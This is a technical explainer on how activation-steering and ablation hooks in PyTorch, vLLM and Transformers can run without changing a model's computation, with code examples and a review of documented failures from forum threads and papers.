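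PyTorch's developers later added support for hooks in TorchScript. Debian's packaged copy of PyTorch's *test_hooks.py* contains tests that compile modules with one or several hooks, including hooks on submodules. In versions with this support, a hook that TorchScript cannot compile can stop the script with an error. In *Are jit.script & prune.ln_structured incompatible?*, a user pruned a model (deleted some of its weights) with a PyTorch tool that uses a pre-hook, then got an `AttributeError` when compiling it. The silent loss of hooks during compilation is therefore mainly a concern for results from old versions of PyTorch.

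### CUDA graphs replay the GPU work without the Python code

A GPU does the arithmetic in a large model, but the CPU has to launch each operation, and one pass through the model can involve hundreds or thousands of launches. When each pass processes only one new token, the launches can take up a large share of the time. CUDA graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's GPUs, reduce this overhead. The software records the sequence of GPU operations once, a step called capture, and then replays the whole sequence with a single launch.

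The hook is Python code, so it runs on the CPU. It runs during capture, and the GPU operations it launches are recorded. During replay, according to NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, "CPU code within the graph region is skipped". If the researcher registers a hook after capture, its operations are not in the recording, so it has no effect on replayed passes.

A hook registered before capture can fail more subtly, because its dose may be frozen:

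```python
alpha = 0.0
def steer(module, args, output):
    return output + alpha * v

layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
graph = torch.cuda.CUDAGraph()
with torch.cuda.graph(graph):
    y = model(x)

alpha = 8.0
graph.replay()
```

This sketch leaves out the warm-up run that normally comes first. During capture, `alpha` is an ordinary Python number equal to 0, and the graph records the multiplication with that value. The replay therefore multiplies `v` by 0, even though `alpha` is now 8. A sweep over ten doses would give ten copies of the unsteered result. If `alpha` had been 4 during capture, every run would get a dose of 4, including the one labeled as the baseline. NVIDIA lists these outdated values, which it calls "stale scalars", as a cause of wrong results from CUDA graphs.

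The dose can still vary if it is stored in GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* explains that a graph records memory addresses during capture and uses the same addresses in every replay. If `alpha` is a GPU tensor, `alpha.fill_(8.0)` writes a new number at the old address, and the next replay uses it. `alpha = torch.tensor(8.0, device="cuda")` instead creates a new tensor at a different address, and the graph keeps reading from the old address. If PyTorch has reused that memory, the replay can produce corrupted output or crash.

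| When the hook was registered, and how the dose is stored | Effect of a replay | Calls that a counter in the hook records |
|---|---|---|
| After capture | No edit | None |
| Before capture, dose as a Python number | The dose from the time of capture | Only those up to capture |
| Before capture, dose in a GPU tensor that the researcher overwrites in place | The current dose | Only those up to capture |
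| Before capture, dose in a GPU tensor that she replaces with a new one | Whatever is at the old address | Only those up to capture |

The counter reads the same in the last three rows, although only one of them gives the researcher the dose she asked for.

Some hooks do stop the program. NVIDIA's *Capture Failures* says that operations which make the CPU wait for a result from the GPU, such as `.item()` or `.cpu()`, cause capture to fail immediately with an explicit error. A hook that copies activations to the CPU would trigger this error. The steering hook above only adds and multiplies on the GPU, so it raises no error during capture.

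### What happens in an inference engine

vLLM uses CUDA graphs by default. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the default mode, `FULL_AND_PIECEWISE`, uses one graph of the entire model for ordinary decode passes. For other passes, such as prefill, it splits the model into pieces, with attention outside the graphs and most other operations inside them. If the software cannot split the model this way, vLLM turns graphs off by default.

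vLLM's source code shows how little of this involves the hook. For each batch shape that needs a full graph, vLLM runs the model once to warm up and once more to capture. From then on, the function that handles a full-graph pass ends by calling `replay()` on the stored graph. If `torch.compile` hasn't already removed the hook's Python code from the run, a hook present from the start fires twice per shape. Its counter might read 40 after vLLM has captured 20 shapes, and still read 40 after a thousand replies.

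vLLM captures its graphs while the engine is starting up. By the time a researcher has an engine object to work with, it is usually too late to register a hook for decode passes. The hook may still work elsewhere. In another mode, `FULL_DECODE_ONLY`, vLLM uses graphs for decode but not for prefill. If the model is also uncompiled, a late hook acts on the prompt and on none of the later passes. For a 50-token reply it fires once instead of 50 times, just as if the researcher had removed it after prefill.

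Whether a hook runs can also depend on batch size, because vLLM runs a batch without a graph when no captured graph fits it. In an uncompiled model, a hook added after graph capture could therefore work on unusually large batches and do nothing on small ones, so changing the number of prompts per batch would change the apparent effect of steering.

SGLang, another inference engine, also treats the stages of generation separately. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes separate components for prefill and decode, each with its own way of capturing graphs. It also describes others for speculative decoding, in which a draft step that takes little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. SGLang's full-graph option runs no part of the pass in ordinary Python. A hook that works in one of these components may not work in the others.

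The simplest remedy is to turn CUDA graphs off. vLLM recommends the graph mode `NONE` for debugging, and the forum thread *Don't get more KV Cache when running with --enforce-eager* discusses the start-up flag `--enforce-eager`, which also disables them. ("Eager" execution means Python runs the model's code line by line.) vLLM has separate settings for CUDA graphs and compilation, so a researcher who changes only the graph mode should check that `torch.compile` is off too. Eager execution is slower, which matters in a study with thousands of long replies.

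### How vLLM Hook installs its edits

vLLM Hook takes the other route and makes steering part of the recorded graph. The researcher first works on an ordinary copy of the model to find the layers and vectors she wants. She then writes them into a configuration file, along with the steering method and the coefficient. The plug-in uses this file to set up the copy that vLLM runs, which also avoids the mistake of hooking a separate development copy.

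The code that reads or changes activations must run inside vLLM's GPU worker, the part of the engine that runs the model. According to Ko and colleagues, the developers built version 0 of the plug-in by writing their own variant of the standard worker and replacing its `load_model` method. Version 1 uses the extension setting `worker_extension_cls`, through which vLLM adds the plug-in's methods to its usual worker. The plug-in has three such extensions: one captures hidden states, one captures attention queries and keys, and one steers.

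By default, each of them builds its operation into vLLM's CUDA graphs, so replaying the graph repeats the operation. In the listing for queries and keys, this default path uses no forward hooks. It reserves a fixed block of memory for each layer and wraps the functions that prepare the inputs and execute the model, so that the plug-in can collect the data around each pass. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* also recommends moving CPU code that has to run on every replay outside the graph.

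Users of the steering extension can change the method, coefficient, layers and vector for each request. Constants recorded at capture cannot change between requests, so either the graph has to read these values from memory that the software updates between passes, or the engine has to choose among several graphs.

Version 1 can also install ordinary PyTorch forward hooks on selected modules, but Ko and colleagues note that these run only in eager mode. A researcher who ports her own `steer` function to vLLM this way therefore has to either run without CUDA graphs or rewrite the edit as an operation that the plug-in can build into them.

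## How can a hook run and still not change the intended computation?

PyTorch's call to the hook is only the second of the eight steps from script to score, so the edit can still get lost or change a part of the computation that the researcher did not mean to touch. Usually the hook's author has made a wrong assumption about the tensor's type, its precision, which tokens it holds, or how it relates to the residual stream.

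### Edits that never leave the hook

The shortest way to lose an edit is to forget the return statement:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    output = output + alpha * v
```

Suppose a forward hook runs `output = output + vector` but has no return statement. The addition creates a new tensor, and the assignment gives it the local name `output`. When the function ends, Python discards the new tensor and returns `None`, so PyTorch keeps the original output. PyTorch raises no error because hooks that only record activations also return `None`.

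If the second line were `output += alpha * v`, steering would work even without a return statement, because `+=` writes the sum into the tensor's existing memory, which the next layer reads.

An in-place edit has to reach the model's own tensor, though, and it is easy to edit a copy instead:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output.float()
    h += alpha * v
```

The `.float()` method converts a tensor to 32-bit numbers. If the model already runs in that format, PyTorch returns the same tensor and the hook's edit works. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so `.float()` makes a new tensor. The hook edits the new tensor, and the model keeps using the old one. Someone could test this hook on a small model in 32-bit precision, see a clear effect, and then get a null result on a larger model in bfloat16.

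Indexing can also make a hook edit a copy of the activations. `h = output[:, 5:7]` gives a view, which shares memory with `output`, so `h += alpha * v` steers the tokens at positions 5 and 6. `h = output[:, [5, 6]]` copies the same two tokens, so the same `+=` has no effect on the model. Selecting tokens with a true/false mask also makes a copy. The single statement `output[:, [5, 6]] += alpha * v` does work, because Python writes the result back into `output`.

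A pre-hook can run without receiving the module's input. In vLLM's code for Llama models, each layer calls its attention module with keyword arguments, `positions=positions, hidden_states=hidden_states`. A pre-hook on that module receives an empty tuple unless the researcher has registered it to receive keyword arguments. Reading `args[0]` then raises an error, but a hook that first checks `if args:` skips the edit every time.

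### Layers that return a tensor where they once returned a tuple

The steering hook in *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, ends with `return output + steering_vec`. That line works only if the layer returns a single tensor. For a long time, many layers in the Transformers library returned a tuple, with the residual stream first and sometimes extras such as attention weights after it. Adding a tensor to a tuple raises a `TypeError`, so researchers edited `output[0]` instead. Some layers in the library now return the tensor alone, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch.

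The public record does not give one clear date for when layers stopped returning a tuple. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, the release notes for that version of the library, describes a refactor that moved the handling of optional outputs from the models' forward code to a separate utility. The notes list six breaking changes, but not the change to the layers' return type. According to Hugging Face's *model output tracing*, the library can now collect hidden states with its own hooks on each layer, which presumably removed much of the reason for returning a tuple.

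A later version number comes from *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026), which repairs an NVIDIA example that replaces Llama's layers with faster ones. The replacement layer returned a one-item tuple, and the example failed with version 4.57 and above. This shows when one example failed, but the change may have reached different models in different releases. Researchers should therefore print `type(output)` for their own model and installation rather than rely on a version number.

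The table shows what happens to five common hooks. In each of them, `e` stands for `alpha * v`.

| Code in the hook | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `return (output[0] + e,) + output[1:]` | Steers every prompt | Crashes in the hook |
| `return (output[0] + e, *output[1:])` | Steers every prompt | Crashes in the next layer, which receives a tuple |
| `if isinstance(output, tuple): return (output[0] + e,) + output[1:]` | Steers every prompt | Skips the edit silently |
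| `output[0].add_(e)` | Steers every prompt | Steers only the first prompt in the batch |
| `return output + e` | Crashes in the hook | Steers every prompt |

The third hook is a silent no-op. The `isinstance` check is a precaution, but the hook has no code for the case where the check fails, so Python reaches the end of the function and returns `None`.

The fourth is harder to notice because it works on a single prompt. `add_` is PyTorch's in-place addition. With a batch of 16 prompts, the new output has the shape 16 × tokens × width, so `output[0]` is the first prompt's activations and the other 15 prompts go unsteered. Only 25 prompts in a test set of 400 get the vector. If full steering would raise refusals from 40% to 60%, the measured rate would be about 41%, and by the dilution formula given earlier, recovering the original power would take 256 times as many prompts. If the script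 also sorts prompts by length before batching them, each steered prompt is the longest or shortest in its batch.

A hook that edits particular tokens can change the wrong values if it expects a tuple and the module returns a tensor. The line `output[0][:, 5] = 0` sets the whole activation at token position 5 to zero for every prompt when `output` is a tuple. If `output` is a tensor, the same line runs without an error but sets coordinate 5 to zero at every token of the first prompt.

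The steering vector can also be wrong. Suppose the researcher measures activations one prompt at a time with `output[0][0, -1]`. This gives the last token's vector if the module returns a tuple, but if it returns a tensor, the result is a single number, the last coordinate at the first token. The difference of means is then also a single number, and PyTorch adds it to every coordinate without raising an error. Models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a token's coordinates before each attention or MLP block and so removes the constant. The hook runs, returns a changed tensor and changes the residual stream, but the model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding. Llama models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average, so the constant can affect the predictions, but it still isn't the direction the researcher meant to test.

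### Small edits and bfloat16 rounding

Even correct code can lose part of an edit to rounding. A bfloat16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their magnitude. Between 16 and 32, the gap is 0.125.

In a residual stream of width 4,096, each coordinate of a unit vector with equal coordinates is 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.0156. With α = 2, the hook adds 0.03125 to every activation coordinate. PyTorch then rounds each sum to the nearest bfloat16 value or, if two are equally close, to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

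| Size of the activation coordinate | Spacing of bfloat16 values | Effect of adding 0.03125 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.03125 | Moves by exactly one step |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | A tie, so about half the coordinates move by 0.0625 and the rest stay put |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | Stays put |

If a steering vector adds 0.03125 to an activation coordinate of 20 in bfloat16, the result rounds back to 20, because the next value the format can represent is 20.125. The edit survives only in the small coordinates, so the steering is weaker and points in a somewhat different direction.

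Adding the same small vector at ten layers in a row does not avoid this problem, because PyTorch rounds after each addition and removes the change each time. The ten additions total 0.3125, which would be more than enough to change a coordinate of 20 if applied at once.

Coordinates of this size do occur. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the written reasoning of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models by adding a steering vector at paragraph breaks. In the smallest model, the activations after layer 20 have an average length of about 900 in 2,048 dimensions, which gives a root-mean-square coordinate of 900/√2048, or about 20. If the coordinates were normally distributed around zero, roughly 42% would be above 16 in absolute value. In practice, a few very large coordinates often account for much of the length, so the share could be much lower.

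Vitenko's own edits are too large for rounding to erase. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the activation itself, or about 20 per coordinate if it were spread evenly. A vector of length 2 is only about 0.2% as long as the activation and might do nothing even in exact arithmetic. Rounding matters most when someone reuses a fixed α from another model or layer. *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, a short forum post, reports that the length of the residual stream grows with depth in four model families. The same α can therefore lose much of its effect to rounding at a late layer even if it loses none at an early one.

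Doing the addition in 32-bit precision and then converting back to bfloat16 doesn't help, because the conversion rounds the result in the same way. If the hook returns the 32-bit tensor instead, the next layer will usually crash, since its weights are in bfloat16. The researcher can run the whole model in 32-bit precision, which takes twice the memory, or use a larger dose. Model developers also use 32-bit precision for sensitive steps. For example, bfloat16 rounds 257 to 256, so a copy of older Llama code, *modeling llama*, computes token positions in 32-bit precision, with a comment that bfloat16 loses precision on long contexts.

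### The edit lands on the wrong tokens

Consider again a 200-token prompt and a 50-token reply, with the KV cache on. A researcher who wants to steer only the reply might write:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    output[:, 200:] += alpha * v
```

A hook receives only the tokens in the current pass, so indexing by position in the full sequence can select nothing. Suppose a researcher wants to steer only the reply to a 200-token prompt, so her hook adds a vector to positions 200 onwards. During prefill, the tensor has positions 0 to 199, so that slice is empty. In each decode pass, the tensor has only position 0, so the slice is empty again. PyTorch allows adding a vector to an empty slice, so the hook runs 50 times without raising an error or changing any activations.

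With the cache off, the second pass covers 201 positions and the hook edits the last one, as she intended. So the same script gives a null result or an effect depending on a setting that most people think affects only speed.

Many hooks use the number of positions to tell prefill from decode. With `if output.shape[1] > 1:`, the hook edits all 200 prompt tokens and skips the 49 decode passes. With `== 1`, it does the reverse. Either can be what the researcher intends, and some researchers want a different steering strength in each phase. The code in *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, sets a strength of 1.0 for prefill and 0.5 for decode.

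However, the number of tokens in a pass doesn't reliably show whether it is a prefill or decode pass. An inference engine may process a long prompt in chunks. If it splits a 193-token prompt into chunks of 64, the last chunk has one token and looks just like a decode pass. In speculative decoding, the main model checks several new tokens at once, so those passes look like prefill.

vLLM has a more basic difference. It joins the tokens of all the requests in a batch end to end, so the tensor has no separate batch dimension. Its second dimension is the width of the residual stream, which is never 1, and a hook that waits for a length of 1 there never makes its edit. The listing by Ko and colleagues for recording attention queries and keys in vLLM therefore slices out each request's tokens separately.

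Researchers also count tokens in different ways. Vitenko starts steering at token 256, counting only generated tokens. Someone reproducing this who also counted a 200-token prompt would start steering at the 56th generated token. She would also have to recognise paragraph breaks as Vitenko does, by looking for at least two newline characters anywhere in the token's text. Tokenizers often have one token for two newlines and another for a full stop followed by two newlines, so a hook that checks for a single token ID misses many of the paragraph breaks where it should steer.

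#### Padding and chat templates

Suppose a researcher wants to edit a word at position 30 in a 150-token prompt, and she runs that prompt in a batch with a 200-token one. With left padding, the software adds 50 padding tokens to the start of the shorter prompt to make the lengths match, which moves the word to position 80. The hook still edits position 30, which is now padding. The attention mask stops real tokens from attending to padding, so the edit has no effect on the reply. If the 200-token prompt has its own target word at position 30, the hook steers that prompt correctly, because it has no padding.

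Right padding keeps the word at position 30, but the last position of the shorter prompt is then padding, so `output[:, -1]` selects padding. *Implementing activation steering* warns about this and recommends left padding for researchers who measure the steering vector at the last token. It also cautions against adding the vector to padding tokens. Testing one prompt at a time would show neither fault, since a batch of one needs no padding.

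Chat templates also shift token positions, because they add markers around each message and often a system prompt before the first one. If these add 25 tokens in front of the request, a word at position 30 in the bare request moves to position 55 in the full prompt. An edit at position 30 then lands on the sixth token of the request. The last token also changes from the end of the user's text to, usually, part of the marker that opens the model's turn. Some scripts write the template out as text and then tokenize it with the default settings, which can add a second beginning-of-text token and shift everything by one more position.

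With any of these offsets, the hook still edits activations, but in the wrong place. Steering often works on neighbouring tokens too, so the effect may be weaker rather than absent. A researcher is less likely to suspect her code when the numbers look plausible.

#### Keys and values left over from an unsteered run

Prefix caching reuses the KV cache across requests. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the engine uses the stored keys and values and skips that part of the prefill. This saves a lot of computation when many requests share a long system prompt, but it is a problem for steering experiments, which run the same prompts twice, once with the vector and once without.

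Suppose the engine stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and the researcher runs the unsteered baseline first. The 200-token prompt fills 12 blocks, or 192 tokens, with 8 left over. In the steered run, the engine finds the 12 blocks and processes only the last 8 prompt tokens. What happens next depends on the edit:

- If she wanted to steer every token, the vector reaches the last 8 prompt tokens and the 49 tokens of the decode passes, but the model still attends to unsteered keys and values for the other 192.
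- If she wanted to steer only the prompt, 8 tokens out of 200 get the vector.
- If she wanted to steer the word at position 30, the edit never happens, because that token does not pass through the layer at all.

Running the steered condition first contaminates the baseline instead. The baseline then attends to steered keys and values for 192 tokens, which makes it more like the steered condition and shrinks the difference between them. Shuffling the order of the runs would only mix the two problems.

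The cache is working as designed. In a post about extracting hidden states, vLLM explains that a token's hidden state, like its cached keys and values, is valid only for the prefix before it. In an ordinary model, the preceding tokens are enough to identify a cache entry. Once a hook edits the residual stream, the entry also depends on the vector, the dose, the layer and the edited positions. If the engine looks up entries by their tokens alone, it does not distinguish a steered prompt from the same prompt without steering.

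The researcher can turn prefix caching off or clear the cache between conditions. She should also check scripts that don't use an inference engine for the same problem, because people often save time by computing the cache for a long shared prompt once and reusing it in every run. If they compute it before registering the hook, every dose in the sweep starts from the same unsteered cache.

### vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts

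In vLLM, even the right layer and token leave a choice of tensor. Its Llama layer returns a pair, `hidden_states` and `residual`, and neither is the full residual stream. The source code shows how they fit together. Call the pair that enters a layer m and r:

1. The first normalization step adds m to r, stores the sum as the new r, and passes a normalized copy to attention.
2. Attention produces an output a.
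3. The second normalization step adds a to r, stores the sum, and passes a normalized copy to the MLP.
4. The MLP produces a new m, and the layer returns m and r without adding them.

vLLM delays the addition until the first step of the next layer so that it can combine it with the normalization. The residual stream after the layer, h in the earlier notation, is therefore m + r. A researcher used to Transformers will probably mistake the first item of the tuple for h, but in vLLM that item is only the output of the layer's MLP.

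For ordinary steering, this mistake does no harm:

(m + αv) + r = (m + r) + αv = h + αv

The next layer adds the two parts together, so adding αv to either one has the same effect. Adding it to both would add 2αv in total.

Directional ablation is different. Here the researcher removes a direction instead of adding one, to see whether the model still behaves the same without it. With a unit vector u, the intended edit is

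h′ = h − (u·h)u

where u·h measures how far h extends along u. Since h = m + r, the amount to remove is (u·m)u + (u·r)u. A hook that edits only the first item removes (u·m)u and leaves (u·r)u in place.

Suppose the MLP output is m = (1, 2) and the residual is r = (9, 3), so their sum is h = (10, 5). Ablating the direction u = (1, 0) from h should give (0, 5). If the hook edits only m, it gets (0, 2), and the next layer computes (0, 2) + (9, 3) = (9, 5). The hook has removed only 1 of the 10 units along u. Real models will often have a similar imbalance, because r contains the embedding and everything that the earlier layers and the current attention block have written, while m comes from a single MLP. Most of the component along u remains, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't need u. She has tested only whether the model needs what one MLP writes along u, which is a reasonable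 but much narrower experiment.

Steering adds a fixed vector, and adding it to one part of the sum h = m + r shifts the whole sum by that vector. Ablation removes the component along u by projection, which has to be applied to every part. Ablating u from m and r separately gives the right answer, but other edits need the sum itself. For example, to set the component of h along u to a chosen value c, the hook needs u·h. If it uses u·m instead, the final component is c + u·r.

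The same goes for a dose that depends on the activation's length. Vitenko adds a vector of length α‖h‖. Computing the length from the MLP output m alone would give a different dose, and a much smaller one wherever m is short compared with the residual stream, so Vitenko's hook edits the sum of the two tensors.

For ablation, such a hook could look like this:

```python
def ablate(module, args, output):
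    m, r = output
    h = m + r
    h = h - (h @ u)[:, None] * u
    return h, torch.zeros_like(r)
```

The hook puts the edited stream in the first item of the layer's output and zeros in the second, so the next layer recovers the edited stream when it adds the two. Like other PyTorch hooks in vLLM, this hook needs eager execution.

The split also matters when measuring directions. Taking a difference of means over `output[0]` in vLLM gives a direction in the MLP's output, which may differ from the direction in the residual stream. In Transformers, the layer's output is the full stream, and adding a v computed there to either part in vLLM is arithmetically correct.

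Another version of the problem occurs in mixture-of-experts models, where the MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs. If a hook adds αv to the output of one expert, only the tokens sent to that expert get the vector, and a token for which that expert has a weight of 0.1 gets only 0.1αv. Vitenko makes the edit after the layer combines the experts' outputs, so every token can get the full vector.

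## What do documented failures look like?

Few public accounts of failed interventions follow an experiment from an odd result to its cause. Most are forum threads, appendices or short remarks in methods sections, and some end before anyone finds the fault.

### Identical answers on POPE

One of the fullest accounts of a suspected silent no-op is the Hugging Face forum thread *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*. The poster tried to steer LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about images, away from reporting objects that aren't there, and tested it on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog?". The model's answers were identical with and without steering.

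The method computes a new vector for each token instead of adding a fixed one. At each of 18 layers, the code estimates s, the share of attention that the current token pays to the image, averaged over the attention heads. If s is below a target τ, the code computes g, the gradient of s with respect to the token's residual-stream vector. This is the direction that raises s fastest. The code then adds

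θ = α · (τ − s)/‖g‖² · g

A small move θ changes s by about g·θ, so with α = 1 the edit should bring s up to τ. During prefill, the code edits only the last prompt token, because the model predicts "Yes" or "No" from that position. The poster also tried τ = 0.5 and α = 4, and the answers still matched the baseline.

The poster suspected the model's architecture. Perhaps the gradient vanished going back through RMSNorm, the next normalization step suppressed the edit, or the keys the code computed did not match those in the KV cache. Another user suggested that either the edit never affected the forward pass that produced the answer, or it did raise attention to the image but the yes/no decision depends on something else.

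The same user proposed separating them by running one forward pass over the prompt with steering and one without, skipping `generate` and the cache, and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" between the two runs. If the scores match to within numerical noise on many prompts, the intervention is probably a silent no-op. If the scores change but the answers stay the same, the intervention is taking effect but is too weak or aimed at the wrong thing.

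The user thought a no-op was most likely and pointed to differences between the code's estimate of attention and the model's own calculation, such as the missing attention mask and the hard-coded image position. These explanations look weak. The last token of a single prompt can attend to everything before it, so the mask makes no difference. The code treats positions 1 to 576 as the image although the prompt begins with "USER:", so it is probably off by only a few tokens. A poor estimate of attention would also usually produce a wrong vector rather than no vector, so the scores would still change.

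The posted code suggests two other explanations. It edits the residual stream only when s is below τ. If the model already paid enough attention to the image, the steering code ran at every layer and added nothing. Raising τ to 0.5 makes this less likely, but the code never logs whether it made an edit, so the possibility remains.

The other candidate is a line that caps the factor (τ − s)/‖g‖² at 0.5 to keep the residual stream stable. Suppose s is 0.1, τ is 0.2 and g has length 0.01. The factor should be about 1,000, which gives an edit of length 10. With the cap, the edit has length 0.005 and raises s by about 0.00005 instead of 0.1. Raising τ has no effect because the factor is already at its cap, and raising α to 4 only increases the length to 0.02. With these values of s and τ, the cap applies unless g is longer than about 0.45, which would mean that an edit of length 1 raises the image's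 share of attention by roughly 45 percentage points.

This would explain why stronger settings did nothing, but it is a guess, since the poster did not report the length of g and nobody in the thread mentioned the cap. If it is right, the one-pass test would be hard to interpret. The scores would barely move, which would look like a no-op even though the code had run and the problem was the steering strength.

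The poster wrote back that the advice had helped "pinpoint exactly what was happening", but didn't say what that was. The rest of the thread is about where normalization happens in a Llama layer. The thread ends without a logit comparison or new POPE results, so the cause is not public.

### An exact zero that disappeared at a larger dose

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a second suspicious null. The study fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. It included seven runs across five models, with three random seeds for one of the models. Zolfaghari took the difference between the two copies' mean activations, added it to the copy trained on correct answers, and measured how often that copy answered incorrectly.

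In a pilot with a fixed steering strength α, two of the seven runs showed exactly zero effect. The zeros disappeared when Zolfaghari scaled the steering strength to each model's average activation norm.

This is consistent with an edit that was too small for some models. At those layers, the average activation length ranged from about 29 in Qwen2.5-7B to 126 in Gemma-2-9B. An edit of length 5 would be about 18% of the average in Qwen and 4% in Gemma. If the software always picks the most probable token, such a small edit may leave the text unchanged. An exact zero can also occur when the text changes, if as many answers become wrong as become right.

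A dead hook explains the results less well, because a hook that never runs would not start working when α changes. But the evidence doesn't rule it out. Zolfaghari does not report which two runs gave zero, what the fixed α was, whether the steered replies matched the baseline word for word, or any measurement of the edited activations. If the steering code changed along with α, the new version could have fixed an unnoticed fault. It is also unclear whether the pilot's α was calibrated, since the methods section calls it "fixed and norm-calibrated" (presumably a slip) and the results section calls it non-calibrated.

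The calibrated runs don't show that the direction matters either. The smallest non-zero dose added a vector as long as the activation, and example replies at such doses often repeated a single token or short string dozens of times. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of incorrect answers was 53% without steering, 80% at a dose of +1 and 78% at −1. Damage to the model would explain an increase at both doses better than a direction for wrong answers would. In one of the Gemma runs, the results at +2 and −2 differed by one answer out of 60. Zolfaghari doesn't conclude that the direction is causal or that it isn't, and suggests testing doses between 0 and 1.

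*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) draws a much bolder conclusion from a similar result. It reports steering eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop the model from answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The steering pushed the neurons towards their values in runs with the correct answer, at strengths from 0 to 10, but no strength corrected the error. The paper calls this "strong evidence for irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for handling decimals correctly.

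Most of the neurons had nearly the same activation in correct and incorrect runs, so there was almost nothing to add. The paper dismisses one steering value, 0.113, as too small to be effective, yet describes a smaller one, 0.064, as the only meaningful one. The experiment changed very little, and there is no sign that a hook failed. The small differences are a reason to look for the error in other neurons.

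### Faults that researchers caught in their own experiments

Researchers who found the fault themselves give more complete accounts. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied language-model agents that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. The agent sees three items and must either pick one or ask a question. While looking for an internal direction behind this choice, the researchers caught five bugs in their experimental software.

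| Fault | What it did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The code that loaded OLMo-3 left an attention weight unfilled | Different prompts gave identical activations at the last token | A check that different prompts produce different activations |
| The software did not stop a reply at the end-of-turn marker | The next speaker's label stuck to the answer, so `d1` became `d1user` | A comparison of the unedited model with its own earlier behaviour |
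| The software recorded activations after preprocessing the model's weights | A dictionary of features trained on raw activations received the wrong values | A large reconstruction error, which prompted an audit |
| A model stayed on the CPU | It would have run slowly | An error at load time |
| The unedited model stayed in GPU memory | The largest model ran out of memory | The out-of-memory error |

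Zavattari and colleagues judge that either of the first two faults would have led to a false conclusion. The last two stopped the program, so they could not have led to one.

With the OLMo-3 fault, a probe would have trained on meaningless activations. The fault would also have affected patching, which tests causes by copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's. At the last token, a patch would have replaced a vector with an identical one, giving an exact null even with a working hook. The fault led the researchers to exclude OLMo-3 at first. They later loaded it differently, and steering then turned at least 72% of its needless questions on held-out requests into actions.

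The end-of-turn fault would have produced a false positive instead. It made the unedited OLMo-3 look worse than it was, so every edit looked better by comparison. After the repair, the rate of needless questions in the unedited models was within 8 percentage points of the earlier rate in all 13 comparisons.

The dictionary fault is the most worrying of the five because the reconstruction error, which prompted the audit, was almost the same whether the code was broken or working. It was 8.65 before the repair and 8.58 after it because the error measure was unsuitable for the data. The researchers found the fault by reading the code and never measured its effect on the later analysis.

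*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an audit of existing code for GPT-2 that found a hook making its edit in the wrong place. The hook was meant to remove one attention head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by that point, so the hook removed what all the heads had written to those coordinates and left the chosen head's contribution to the other coordinates intact.

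Scoring can hide an effect too. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) is about whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it remembers. The researchers originally scored only replies that clearly followed either the passage or the model's memory. In one comparison, 41% of replies were unclear under steering, against 27% with a random vector. If the model followed the passage in 60% of the clear replies in both conditions, this scoring would show no difference, even though it would have followed the passage on 35% of all questions under steering and 44% with the random vector. When the researchers instead scored every question in a set fixed before steering, one estimated effect went from −0.040 to −0.162, although the intervention was the same.

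The closest case to a withdrawn result comes from outside interpretability. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examines how language models improve source code reconstructed from compiled programs. One ablation was supposed to break the links between where a program defines a value and where it uses it. The first version made a consistent one-to-one substitution, which preserves every link. The researchers discovered this when they measured how many links survived, after a full draft had already reported a result from that version. When they corrected the ablation, only one of the two claims at stake held up.

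Tests of software agents can go wrong in the same way. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of two ways for coding agents to reach their tools. In one configuration, a tool server received the name of a credential instead of its value, so the API rejected every call. The agent still used the tools, finished part of the task and ran up a normal-looking cost, and only its closing message mentioned the problem. Before the fix, more than 40% of the spending on that interface appeared to produce no completed work; afterwards the figure was 12.9%. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) reports that a development tool's hook for recording whether software tests passed failed to register the results in 4 of 12 projects. The tool could not distinguish an unobserved test run from a failed one. Moreira identified some causes, such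 as output the hook could not read, but in some cases the hook never ran, for reasons still unknown.

### How common are these failures?

A modest search of papers and the web found no published correction in which researchers withdrew a null result from a steering or ablation experiment because the hook had never run. A longer search might find one, but such corrections are evidently uncommon.

The lack of public corrections is weak evidence of how often hooks fail. A correction appears only if researchers publish the null result, someone finds the fault, and someone announces it. Suppose researchers publish 5% of the nulls that come from dead hooks, and 5% of those later receive a public correction. On average, it would take 400 dead hooks to produce one correction, and even with 1,200 there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the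 real ones.

Many failures would never be publicly documented. If a researcher finds the broken hook before publication, she fixes it and reports the new result, perhaps without mentioning the old one. If she doesn't find it, she may drop the project because steering seemed to have no effect. A published null result looks the same whether or not the hook worked, unless the paper includes a separate check of the hook.

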